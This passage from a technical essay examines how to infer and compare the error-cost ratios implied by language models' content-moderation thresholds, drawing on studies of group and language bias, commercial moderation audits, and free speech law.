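The four models often failed to distinguish between two definitions of "unsafe" text, one based on harmful intent and the other on usable instructions. When the definitions required different labels, the models got both right for only 6% to 17% of texts in a dataset of chatbot conversations, and for 22% to 53% in three other datasets. For example, Llama-3.1-70B labelled a question about how to get away with murder as unsafe under both definitions, although it contains no instructions.

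The direction of the errors also depended on the definition. In a dataset of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations under the sensitive-language definition, with many false alarms, but only 33% under the intent definition. GPT-5.2 may read the first definition more broadly than the labelling rules specify, and the second more narrowly. If so, an evaluator who converted these errors into cost ratios might wrongly conclude that it gives more weight to wrongful retention under the first definition and to wrongful removal under the second.

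Rewording the policy without changing its meaning shows how much the threshold depends on wording. The evaluator should also include posts that clearly violate one policy and clearly comply with another. If the model labels these posts the same way under both policies, its threshold for borderline posts probably isn't based on the policy it was given.

### Thresholds that training sets by accident

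A developer can also give a model a threshold without choosing one. As the pneumonia classifier showed, giving errors on one class more weight during training distorts the odds implied by a model's scores. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive this distortion from the loss that training minimizes. Let w₁ be the weight on violating posts, w₀ the weight on permitted posts, and s the model's score for a post with a true violation probability of p. With the standard training loss, the expected loss for that post is

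−w₁ p ln(s) − w₀ (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that the best score gives odds of a violation that are w₁/w₀ times the true odds. If the cutoff is 0.5, an evaluator who uses the true probabilities will therefore infer a cost ratio of w₁/w₀.

Changing the mix of training examples has the same effect. Suppose 1% of a platform's posts are violations, and a developer repeats the violating examples until they make up half of the training data. This multiplies the odds of a violation by 99, so a cutoff of 0.5 removes posts whose true probability of being a violation is as low as 1%. In general, a model trained on balanced data with a cutoff of 0.5 has a threshold equal to the platform's share of violations. At the 0.29% rate of hateful tweets found on Twitter, that threshold implies a cost ratio of about 340.

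The distortion can also run the other way. If a developer trains a model on ordinary traffic in which 5% of posts are violations, then uses it on user reports, half of which are violations, the model will understate the odds of a violation by a factor of 19. A cutoff of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.95 and a ratio of about 0.05. Both examples assume that violating and permitted posts otherwise look the same in training and in use.

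If a developer publishes the training weights, an evaluator can divide them out of the scores. This is rarely possible with a general-purpose language model, which has no single pair of weights.

Heavy weights can also make a model worse at recognizing violations. With weights of 99 to 1, the best score is 0.977 for a post with a 30% chance of violation and 0.993 for one with a 60% chance, so learning to tell them apart hardly reduces the loss. Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with ordinary training followed by a correction to the scores. In all seven weighting schemes they tried on chest X-rays and everyday images, ordinary training with the correction gave a lower average weighted loss, and for pneumonia it was 7% lower. They didn't test language models, but they expect the problem to grow with task complexity, so it may be milder for a model that only chooses between keeping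 and removing.

Training can move a language model's threshold even when the examples contain no information about costs. Dong and colleagues altered Qwen3-8B's internal activations to make it more likely to approve of actions, then trained an unaltered copy to imitate the altered model's answers to 940 questions. The copy's crossing point moved from 2.33 to −2.11, with no significant change in its slope. Tests with reversed questions showed that most of the shift on FLIPACT in the four models trained this way was a new preference for answering "Yes".

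Comparing the own-belief and outcome ratios can reveal some of these effects. If training inflated the model's stated probabilities along with its removals, the own-belief ratio could be close to 1 while the outcome ratio was 99. If training affected only the removals, both ratios would be high, just as they would be if the developer had deliberately made the model strict.

### A control protocol for moderation

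An evaluator can test for most of these causes by changing the prompt while keeping the posts fixed:

| Control | What the evaluator changes | Expected result if the threshold reflects error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | "Yes" means remove in half of the prompts and keep in the other half | The same threshold |
| Counterbalanced order | The option to remove comes first in half of the prompts | The same threshold |
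| Stated base rate | The prompt gives the share of violations as 20%, 50% or 80% | The same own-belief threshold, with odds that rise 16-fold from 20% to 80% |
| Stated consequences | The prompt describes what happens after a removal | A lower threshold when wrongful removal does less harm, and a higher one when it does more |
| Paraphrased policy | Several versions of the policy with the same meaning | The same threshold |

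Stating the consequences is the only one of these changes that should move the own-belief threshold, because it changes the costs. Suppose a model has costs of 1 for wrongful removal and 4 for wrongful retention, so its threshold is 0.2. If the prompt explains that authors can appeal and that the platform restores wrongly removed posts within an hour, the cost of wrongful removal might halve, and the threshold should then fall to 0.11. If removal also suspends the author's account, the cost might double, and the threshold should rise to 0.33. The evaluator can't know the exact costs the model would assign, but can predict which way the threshold should move. If the prompt doesn't state the consequences, one model may treat removal as hiding a post and another as punishing its author, which makes their cost ratios hard to compare.

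For reversed labels, full questions answered with "Yes" or "No" are probably safer than arbitrary letters. In FLIPACT, using letter options with "No" listed first changed the ranking of models by slope much more than ordinary rewording did. People also need to check the policy paraphrases, since a small change in wording can alter what the policy forbids. A few members of the reference panel could do this by judging the same posts under each version.

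The evaluator doesn't need to test every combination of these changes, which would take many prompts. Two question directions, two orders and five paraphrases make 20 prompts, or 4,000 decisions for 200 posts. Three base rates and two statements about consequences, each tested with one paraphrase and all four combinations of direction and order, add another 20 prompts and 4,000 decisions.

A single curve can then estimate the threshold and the two main biases together:

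ln[Pr(remove) / Pr(keep)] = k(p − t) + hW + gO

Here k is the slope. W is 1 when "Yes" means remove and −1 when it means keep, and O is 1 when the option to remove comes first and −1 when it comes second. A negative h is a preference for "No", and a positive g is a preference for the first option. The threshold after balancing both wording and order is t. In the opening example, k = 10, t = 0.3 and h = −2 give crossing points of 0.5 when "Yes" means remove and 0.1 when it means keep.

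The evaluator should fit this curve separately for each paraphrase and report the range of thresholds. A range of 0.24 to 0.33 gives ratios between about 3.2 and 2.0, so the model treats wrongful retention as the worse error under every paraphrase. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 gives ratios between about 2.3 and 0.4, so which error looks worse depends on the wording of the policy, and no single ratio describes the model.

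## Whether the ratio is the same across kinds of harm and targeted groups

Suppose a model starts removing posts at a violation probability of 0.30 under a hate speech policy and 0.10 under a self-harm policy. It then weighs wrongful retention 2.33 times as heavily as wrongful removal for hate speech, and 9 times as heavily for self-harm. A single ratio fitted to both sets of posts would fall between these values, depending on the mix of posts, and would describe neither category well. The same problem can arise within one policy if a model removes doubtful posts about one group more readily than those about another.

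These two thresholds are invented, because no published study appears to have measured how a model weighs wrongful removal against wrongful retention for several kinds of harm. Researchers have measured how readily models flag posts about different groups, but nearly all of that work concerns hate speech.

### Comparing ratios between categories

To compare two categories, the evaluator fits a separate removal curve to each and subtracts the logarithms of the ratios. In the example, ln 9 − ln 2.33 = 1.35, so the self-harm ratio is 3.9 times the hate speech ratio.

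With 200 posts per category and decisions as noisy as in the earlier worked example, the standard error of the log ratio would be about 0.12 for hate speech and 0.39 for self-harm. The standard error of the difference between the log ratios would be √(0.12² + 0.39²) = 0.41, and the 95% interval for that difference would run from 0.55 to 2.15. This puts the self-harm ratio between 1.7 and 8.6 times the hate speech ratio. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the two ratios differ, but can't tell precisely by how much.

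To show that the ratio is stable, the whole interval for the difference has to lie close to zero. Failing to find a difference isn't enough. If two categories both had thresholds near 0.3, 200 posts in each would be enough to rule out differences larger than a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. If both thresholds were near 0.1, the same number of posts would be enough to rule out only differences larger than a factor of about 3.

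With many categories, some will have few posts and very uncertain ratios. Partial pooling deals with this by pulling each estimate towards the average of all the categories, and pulling harder when the estimate is less certain. If y is a category's log ratio, s its standard error, μ the average log ratio and τ the typical spread between categories, the pooled estimate is

w × y + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

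If μ is 1.2 and τ is 0.5, the self-harm ratio falls from 9 to about 6.2, while the hate speech ratio barely changes, from 2.33 to 2.38. The spread τ also measures how much the ratio varies across categories. A value of 0.5 means that a typical category's ratio differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, and a value near zero means that one ratio describes all the categories.

The gap between the highest and lowest category is a worse summary because it grows with the number of categories, even when the categories don't truly differ. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 cases per language, the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the usual bootstrap interval for this gap never included zero. They recommend shuffling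 the cases between languages many times to see how large a gap chance produces. An evaluator could do the same with categories of harm, refitting the curves after each shuffle.

### A test for equal costs, and why removal rates mislead

Laidlaw and Russell propose a similar comparison as a test of fairness. Their example is a doctor who may treat patients with and without insurance differently. An observer estimates a threshold from the decisions for each group and checks whether the thresholds are equal. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if they are, the decisions satisfy a fairness criterion called group calibration. Group calibration requires that a single cutoff on some score can reproduce all the decisions, and that people with the same score are equally likely to need treatment regardless of group.

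Different thresholds lead to decisions that violate the criterion only if some posts fall between them. If a model switches at a probability of 0.10 for one group and 0.30 for another, but no post has a probability between those values, it will make the same decisions as a consistent model. Each group therefore needs its own borderline posts.

Comparing how often a model removes posts about each group isn't enough to tell whether the ratio differs between them. In the table, the model removes every post with a violation probability of at least 0.2 in both categories. It therefore weighs wrongful retention four times as heavily as wrongful removal in both, however many posts it removes in each.

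| | Hate speech | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a probability of 0.1 | 60 | 30 |
| Posts with a probability of 0.3 | 30 | 10 |
| Posts with a probability of 0.9 | 10 | 60 |
| Share of posts removed | 40% | 70% |
| Share of removed posts that are violations | 45% | 81% |
| Share of violations kept | 25% | 5% |

The model is equally strict about self-harm and hate speech, and the two categories differ only in how many clear violations they contain. Self-harm has more, so the model removes a larger share of those posts, which can make it look stricter about self-harm. Its hate speech removals are less often correct for the same reason, which can make it look as if it removes those posts on weaker evidence.

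Researchers who study discrimination in police searches call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) addresses it with a threshold test, which infers the level of suspicion at which officers search drivers of each race. Nobody observes suspicion directly, so the test estimates both the thresholds and the distribution of suspicion from the searches and their results. It uses partial pooling, which helps when a police department stops few drivers of some race. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) made the calculation about a hundred times faster.

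A reference panel makes a moderation evaluator's job easier by supplying the violation probabilities that the threshold test has to infer. The test could still be useful for platform records that contain only removals and later verdicts.

### When a gap doesn't reflect different costs

A model can have unequal thresholds on the panel's probabilities even if it weighs errors the same way for each kind of harm. Suppose it switches from keeping posts to removing them at a stated probability of 0.30 for both hate speech and self-harm, so its own-belief ratio is 2.33 for each. Its estimates for hate speech match the panel's, but it overstates the odds of a self-harm violation by a factor of 3.9. By the panel's standards, only 10% of the self-harm posts it puts at 0.30 are violations. The outcome ratios are therefore 2.33 for hate speech and 9 for self-harm, as in the opening example.

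In general, if k is the factor by which a model overstates the odds, the log of the outcome ratio is ln R + ln k. The difference between two categories is therefore

(ln R₁ − ln R₂) + (ln k₁ − ln k₂)

If a model overstates the odds equally in every category, k is the same in each and the second term is zero. Comparisons between categories are therefore somewhat more robust than estimates of any one ratio. To find out whether k varies, the evaluator has to collect the model's stated probabilities in each category and compare own-belief ratios as well.

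Even if the ratio really does differ between categories, the difference may be reasonable. Leaving up a post that encourages suicide could contribute to a death, while wrongly removing a post about recovery usually does less harm, so a ratio of 9 might be defensible. For misinformation, a wrongful removal could be unusually harmful because the removed claim may turn out to be true. What happens after a removal might also vary by category. For example, a platform might direct someone to a helpline after removing their post about self-harm, but suspend someone whose post was hateful.

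Different ratios are harder to defend for groups that the same rule protects. Hate speech may do more damage to a group that already faces violence, which would justify a higher ratio for posts about that group. But wrongful removal might also harm the group more, since its members often write the posts that discuss the abuse against them. If a platform wants unequal protection for either reason, it should say so in its policy.

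### How models compare with human raters

Sachdeva and Boudol provide the most detailed comparison across groups. They had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, then placed the models on the scale of strictness fitted to human raters. All nine chose the more hateful answers more readily than the median human.

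The difference varied a lot between models. A lower severity means that a rater flags more readily. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.2 times those of a rater with a severity of zero. Llama 3.3 70B had a severity below −1, so its odds were more than 2.7 times those of the same zero-severity rater. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52), so the gap with human raters may be shrinking.

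The models flagged some kinds of harm more readily than others. In 30 of 90 combinations of model and question, strictness differed significantly from the model's overall level. All nine models labeled comments as hate speech especially readily, but they generally labeled them less readily as dehumanizing or as calls for violence or genocide. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of human raters labeled it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models. Another described violence against disabled people. Humans and models both rated it violent, but 75% of humans and only 11% of models rated it genocidal.

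Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally but treat almost any negative language near a group's name as hate speech. They suspect safety training causes this broad reading of "hate speech". If they are right, a model could look strict under a policy that bans "hate speech" and lenient under one that bans "dehumanizing language" on the same comments. An evaluator comparing categories should check how much of the difference comes from the wording of their definitions.

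The models' answers also depended on the order of the questions, which originally ran from mild to severe. When the question about genocide came first, most models flagged less readily, and the change was significant for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by almost half.

The researchers used 5,990 comments aimed at 14 groups to estimate how much more or less readily each model flagged comments about each group than its overall strictness predicted. Of the 126 estimates, 82 were significant, far more than chance would produce. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to flag less readily than predicted and the less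 capable ones more readily. The targeted group affected the decisions of Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 the most.

With this much data, even small adjustments can be statistically significant, so the count shows that the target matters but not how much. The adjustments are also relative to human scores, so if human raters underrated hostility towards Muslims, a model that judged those comments correctly would appear too strict.

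These results make a single ratio for all hate speech seem doubtful, but none of the figures measures the ratio itself. The questions are about what a comment contains, not whether to remove it, and a model may choose a more hateful answer because it detects more hostility or because it requires less evidence for that answer.

### Thresholds on a model's own scores

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the study that comes closest to measuring separate thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups by combining group names with fixed phrases, so each group appeared in the same sentences. Seven systems scored the sentences for hatefulness, and six of them also classified each one as hate speech or not. The study then fitted a logistic curve for each system and group to find the score at which the classification changed.

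The crossing points varied between systems and between groups. For Mistral Large, they were about 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. DeepSeek V3's were also mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had lower crossing points, which were effectively zero for some slurs because the models classified nearly every sentence containing them as hate speech. In those cases the fitted threshold lies outside the data, so its exact value means little.

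The formula for R doesn't apply to these crossing points, because the scores measure how hateful a sentence is, not how likely it is to break a rule. Crossing points of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore can't be converted into ratios of 1.5 and 0.67. A higher crossing point also doesn't show that a model is more lenient. If Mistral Large added 0.2 to its scores for all sentences with a certain slur but classified them as before, its crossing point for those sentences would rise by 0.2 without any change in how it treated them.

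The two moderation endpoints, by contrast, each had a single cutoff for every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.629 for Mistral's. But OpenAI's endpoint scored the same hateful sentences an average of 0.814 when they were about Christians and 0.417 when they were about "woke people". Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the bias may have moved from the cutoff to the scores.

Some of these differences may follow from policy. Across the systems, sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.822 and those about interest groups, such as animal rights activists, averaged 0.500. Many hate speech policies cover sexual orientation but not interest groups. The prompts deliberately gave no definition of hate speech, so the scores depended on which groups each model treated as protected. The study had no human judgments to compare with the scores. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are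 Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers have been working on such a comparison, which could supply the violation probabilities needed for an outcome ratio.

### What an audit of commercial services found

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, using four datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful items. The results for Perspective API show how much an estimated ratio can depend on the kind of content. The last column is calculated using the equal-variance signal detection formula with a base rate of 50%.

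| Dataset | Non-hateful items flagged | Hateful items missed | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.10 |
| Civil Comments (long comments) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.26 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (stereotypes) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.74 |
| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.4 |

The four estimates for one service differ 14-fold, but the service surely doesn't weigh errors in four different ways. The estimates more likely differ because its scores run low for hate expressed without slurs and high for short posts full of them. The auditors also matched the service's score categories to each dataset, which may account for some of the variation.

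Hartmann and colleagues note that the services often ranked items better than their accuracy suggested, so poorly chosen cutoffs probably caused some of the errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective API would score a randomly chosen hateful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a better cutoff would raise its accuracy from 62% to about 75%.

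Differences between groups could be extreme. Google's Natural Language API flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people, though only half were hateful. To isolate the effect of a group's name, the auditors also replaced terms for dominant groups with terms for marginalized ones in otherwise identical sentences. This raised hate scores for most marginalized groups, most of all for LGBTQIA+ terms. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latinx people often lowered scores slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

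This may be because 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing neutral identity terms were labeled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data would treat the word "gay" as strong evidence of a violation. Its scores would reflect a much higher base rate of violations among posts about gay people than most platforms have, so it would remove more of these posts at any cutoff.

### Swapping the group in a single sentence

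Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the swapping method to current language models. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group they name. Four models, all from Chinese developers, classified every version and gave a reason.

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full test suite. But when a hateful sentence was about women, Hy4 Preview missed it 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentence about the other six groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed no clear gap. Hy4 Preview also missed hateful sentences about immigrants 2.9 points more often.

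The models' reasons suggest that they interpret the same sentence differently depending on the group it mentions. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on the group. Hy4 missed the women's version of 30 templates, and its reasons showed this contrast in 22 of them. The model appears to assign a lower violation probability to the sentence about women, which is a difference in k and not in R.

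A model's stated reasons may not drive its decision, though. A more direct test would be to ask the model how likely each version is to be a violation. If Hy4 gave a probability of 0.2 for women and 0.7 for trans people, a single threshold could explain both decisions. If it gave 0.5 for both and still flagged only one, its thresholds would differ. Most HateCheck sentences are clear cases, so borderline versions would be more informative.

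Giving the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't significantly reduce the gap for women. But it raised Hy4's gap for immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention, from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the model often gave their absence from the list as its reason. An evaluator who compared thresholds for immigrants under two policies could easily mistake this effect of the definition for a change in the model's priorities.

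Wang and Song also found that apparent differences between groups in wrongful flagging came mostly from the test set. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. The excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points when the comparison used identical templates.

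### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and Perspective API on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory.

The models agreed poorly with the community, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, where 0 is chance. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which nearly every score was below zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful.

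A model that can't distinguish the two uses would remove almost all of these posts even if its ratio were only slightly above what their average violation probability requires, so WildGuard's behaviour isn't necessarily evidence of an extreme aversion to wrongful retention. Such a model's removal curve would be nearly flat, with no well-defined threshold. An evaluator should therefore report the curve's slope for each category alongside the ratio, and give no ratio where removals hardly rise with violation probability.

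Telling a model that reclaimed language is allowed doesn't necessarily make it better at recognizing such language. When Chance and Chang added this exception to ShieldGemma's policy, the average violation probability the model assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 for identifying reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the gain to lower scores overall, not to a better ability to tell the two kinds of post apart, although the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that this ability improved at least a little. In a removal test, most of the change would appear as a higher threshold for removal.

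Part of the disagreement may also arise because the annotators judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, while a model given only the text lacks this information. An evaluator should state the same assumption in the prompt.

### Differences between languages

A model's threshold can also differ between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on hate speech in eleven languages. They measured how often each system flagged harmless posts that resemble hate speech, such as posts that quote it in order to object to it, and how often it missed hateful posts that contain no slurs or insults. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells moderation technology, but they tested none of its products and released their results for each case.

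One system, a toxicity classifier, could barely separate hateful posts from harmless ones in any language, but its typical score for harmless posts ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. With a cutoff of 0.5 in every language, it missed 54% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 42% of harmless ones in French, compared with 25% and 58% in Portuguese. A shift in its scores between languages would explain this without any change in how it weighs the two errors.

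PolyGuard is a guard model trained in all eleven languages. In Arabic, it flagged 69% of harmless posts, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi. Changing the cutoff can't reduce both errors. Native speakers told the same hateful and harmless posts apart fairly well, so the posts weren't unusually ambiguous.

The three guard models flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi written in Latin script than in any other language, but they also missed between 40% and 77% of the hateful posts, their worst results in any language. Reporting only the wrongly flagged posts would hide this failure. In nine of the languages, the two larger guard models ranked posts much better than the small one, but they remained close to chance in Arabic and Hindi.

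Equal ratios do not show that a model is equally accurate across groups. A model could apply the same threshold in English and Arabic but make far more errors of both kinds in Arabic because it understands the posts less well. It would still pass Laidlaw and Russell's test when the test uses the model's own probabilities.

### Sexual content, self-harm, violence and misinformation

There is little evidence on other kinds of harm. Fasching and Lelkes say that categories such as sexual content and violence need separate study because the patterns may differ. The studies that cover these categories don't measure removal thresholds, and most don't concern ordinary posts.

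*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), one of the more relevant studies, compared Google's Gemini with a consensus reference for 290 videos. Gemini missed 48 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones, but these counts combine all types of harm. A separate breakdown by type compares two versions of the audit with each other. It includes 623 sexually suggestive videos but only 25 about suicide or self-harm, which is far too few to locate a threshold near 0.1.

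For images, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that the balance between precision and recall varied with both the moderation system and the type of content. Every system detected stereotypes very poorly, even at a more cautious threshold. This again suggests that the systems missed content more because they failed to recognize it than because they gave little weight to wrongful retention.

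Two other studies suggest indirectly that models treat violence more leniently than some other content. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) scored how far nine models went along with harmless tasks involving harmful text. The average score was 4.8 for graphic violence, between 3.0 and 3.5 for self-harm and sexual content, and 0.9 for hate. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of responses about restricted books and 44.5% of responses about unrestricted ones. They mentioned violence more often for the unrestricted books, which included classics such as *War and Peace*. But a model that works with a violent text might still remove a violent post, so both results are only weak evidence about R.

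An evaluator could build a better test from existing datasets, but would have to add panel votes and many more borderline cases. The datasets in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* include posts about drugs, sexual content and self-harm. *BELLS-O* (2026) sorts harmful requests and responses into 11 categories, including self-harm, sexual content and hate speech, and has a separate benign set. For guard models, the evaluator would also have to check which categories the model's policy covers. Some may fall outside it, as they do for ShieldGemma, and misses in those categories are not evidence of how the model weighs errors.

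Misinformation is the largest gap, since none of these studies tests whether models remove possibly false claims more or less readily than posts that may break other rules. It would be the hardest category to grade. A panel can vote on whether a post breaks a rule against slurs, but its votes on whether a medical claim is false may only reflect how much its members know about medicine. Using expert judges, or claims that later evidence has settled, would give better probabilities, as long as the model hadn't learned the answers in training.

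## Whether the ratio measures a weighting of free speech against safety

Suppose an evaluator has run every control and still finds that a model weighs wrongful retention four times as heavily as wrongful removal. The same labels could come from a model that puts safety ahead of free speech or from one whose training taught it only that operators complain more about abuse left online than about innocent posts taken down.

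A cost ratio can support four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Claim | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The ratio summarizes past labels | Graded posts and a removal curve that fits the model's labels |
| The ratio predicts new labels | Accurate predictions for posts, topics and prompts that played no part in fitting the curve |
| The model has a preference between the two errors | A threshold that moves when the costs change but not when irrelevant wording does, and a similar ratio in other kinds of decision |
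| The preference weighs speech against safety | A threshold that responds to what authors and readers lose, apart from any cost to the platform |

As with the consistency scores in the medical studies, predictions of new labels are good evidence only if they are clearly more accurate than always guessing the model's most common decision.

A preference between the errors should also show up outside labelling. For example, an evaluator could describe two filters and ask the model which one a platform should install. Filter A wrongly removes 30 posts and wrongly keeps 10, while Filter B wrongly removes 10 and wrongly keeps 20. The two filters are equally bad when 30 + 10R = 10 + 20R, which gives R = 2. A model whose labels imply R = 4 should therefore choose Filter A. If it keeps choosing Filter B, it has different ratios for different tasks, and describing it as having a single preference would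 be misleading.

### What the two costs can contain

Even a firm preference between the errors may have little to do with speech or safety, because each error has other costs. Write s for the speech lost through a wrongful removal and b for its other costs, such as appeals and annoyed users. For a wrongful retention, write h for the harm to people, s′ for any speech lost, and b′ for other costs, such as fines. Then

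R = (h + s′ + b′) / (s + b)

Very different costs can give a ratio of 4:

| What determines the ratio | h | s′ | b′ | s | b | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm against speech | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Costs to the platform | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mostly speech on both sides | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Wrongful retention can also suppress speech, because abuse silences people. Vargas Penagos (2024) points out in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?* that leaving up aggressive content about a group can deter its members from joining public debate, just as undue removals can. Meta similarly says in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that it must protect safety, privacy, dignity and authenticity so that everyone feels comfortable expressing themselves. A moderator concerned only with speech could therefore have a ratio well above 1.

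Legal exposure mostly raises the ratio. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes a German law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful content, and an Australian one that requires them to remove "abhorrent violent material" expeditiously. A platform that fears penalties under such laws has a reason to remove doubtful posts, whatever its managers think about free speech. The EU's Digital Services Act partly counteracts this pressure. Vargas Penagos explains that it requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately, with respect for freedom of expression, and to report the error rates of their automated systems.

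Commercial pressure can lower the ratio. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) estimated how refusals affect users' choice of model, using data from LMArena, where people compare models' responses. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones, which helped lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. A developer might make its model less cautious just to keep those users. The pressure is probably weaker in moderation, because the person whose post is removed is usually not the model's customer.

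The people who label a model's training examples may follow company guidelines that account for fines and lost customers, even though the model itself faces neither. The experiments with system prompts showed that the operator's instructions can also move the threshold.

### Free speech law and the cost of errors

Lawyers have long treated free speech as partly a question about errors. The chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech because they fear punishment. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, argued that the doctrine about this effect must shift the risk of error away from speech. Douek quotes this argument alongside the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who took American free speech law as a whole to mean "that false-positives are not to be tolerated." Taken literally, Ely's statement implies a ratio of zero and a threshold of 1, so a moderator would remove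 only posts that were certain to break the rules.

The chilling effect also means a wrongful removal can suppress more than one post. Suppose each wrongful removal leads two other people to withhold lawful posts of equal value. If lost speech is the only harm from a wrongful removal, C_R triples and a ratio of 4 falls to 1.33. A prompt that shows a model one post at a time contains no information about the two withheld posts, so the model's ratio may not account for them.

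Douek argues that platforms can't follow a rule that tolerates errors in only one direction. Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day, so even a 1% error rate would mean about 11,000 mistakes a day. A single rule can also produce both kinds of error. When Facebook banned ads for medical masks in March 2020, its systems hampered volunteers sewing masks and still let scammers' ads through. Douek concludes that platforms should decide which errors they prefer and be candid about it. They make this choice when they design the system, before they see any post.

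It is therefore reasonable to read a threshold as a judgment about speech, though Douek attributes that judgment to the people who design the system. Other legal scholars describe courts similarly. Horwitz (2003), in *Free Speech as Risk Analysis*, calls First Amendment law a form of risk analysis, and *Free Speech Consequentialism* describes balancing speech's harms and benefits as pervasive. But judges publish their reasons, so a reader can see which harms and benefits a court claims to have weighed, whereas a model's label alone gives no reasons and the model's explanation of it may not be accurate.

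### What the public chooses

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans what they would do about false or misleading posts. They used a conjoint experiment, which combines features at random to measure the effect of each. The features included the posts' topic and consequences, whether the account was a repeat offender, its owner's political leaning and its number of followers. Each respondent saw 16 of the 1,728 possible cases, which gave 40,845 judgments.

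Respondents chose removal in 58% of cases about climate change denial, 66% about vaccines, 69% about election denial and 71% about Holocaust denial. Severe consequences, such as deaths, raised the probability of removal by 9 percentage points compared with no consequences, and a repeated offence raised it by 4 points. Their effects on whether respondents suspended the account were larger, at 19 and 17 points respectively.

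These decisions depended heavily on the respondent's own party and little on the political leaning of the account's owner. Only a small minority of Democrats chose to leave misinformation up. Republicans split almost evenly on three topics and mostly chose to leave climate change denial up.

These choices show more directly than moderation labels do how people weigh speech against harm, but they don't reveal a cost ratio. The respondents knew that the posts were false or misleading, so they were deciding what a platform's rule should be rather than what to do when it's unclear whether a post breaks an existing rule.

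The choice of rule can matter more for speech than the ratio does. Suppose one platform bans only direct threats and enforces the ban with a ratio of 9, while another bans all insults and uses a ratio of 0.5. The first will probably leave up far more speech despite its higher ratio. An evaluator who wants to know how a model weighs speech against safety should therefore also give the model cases like those of Kozyreva and colleagues, without a policy, and ask what the platform should do.

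### Meta's higher threshold

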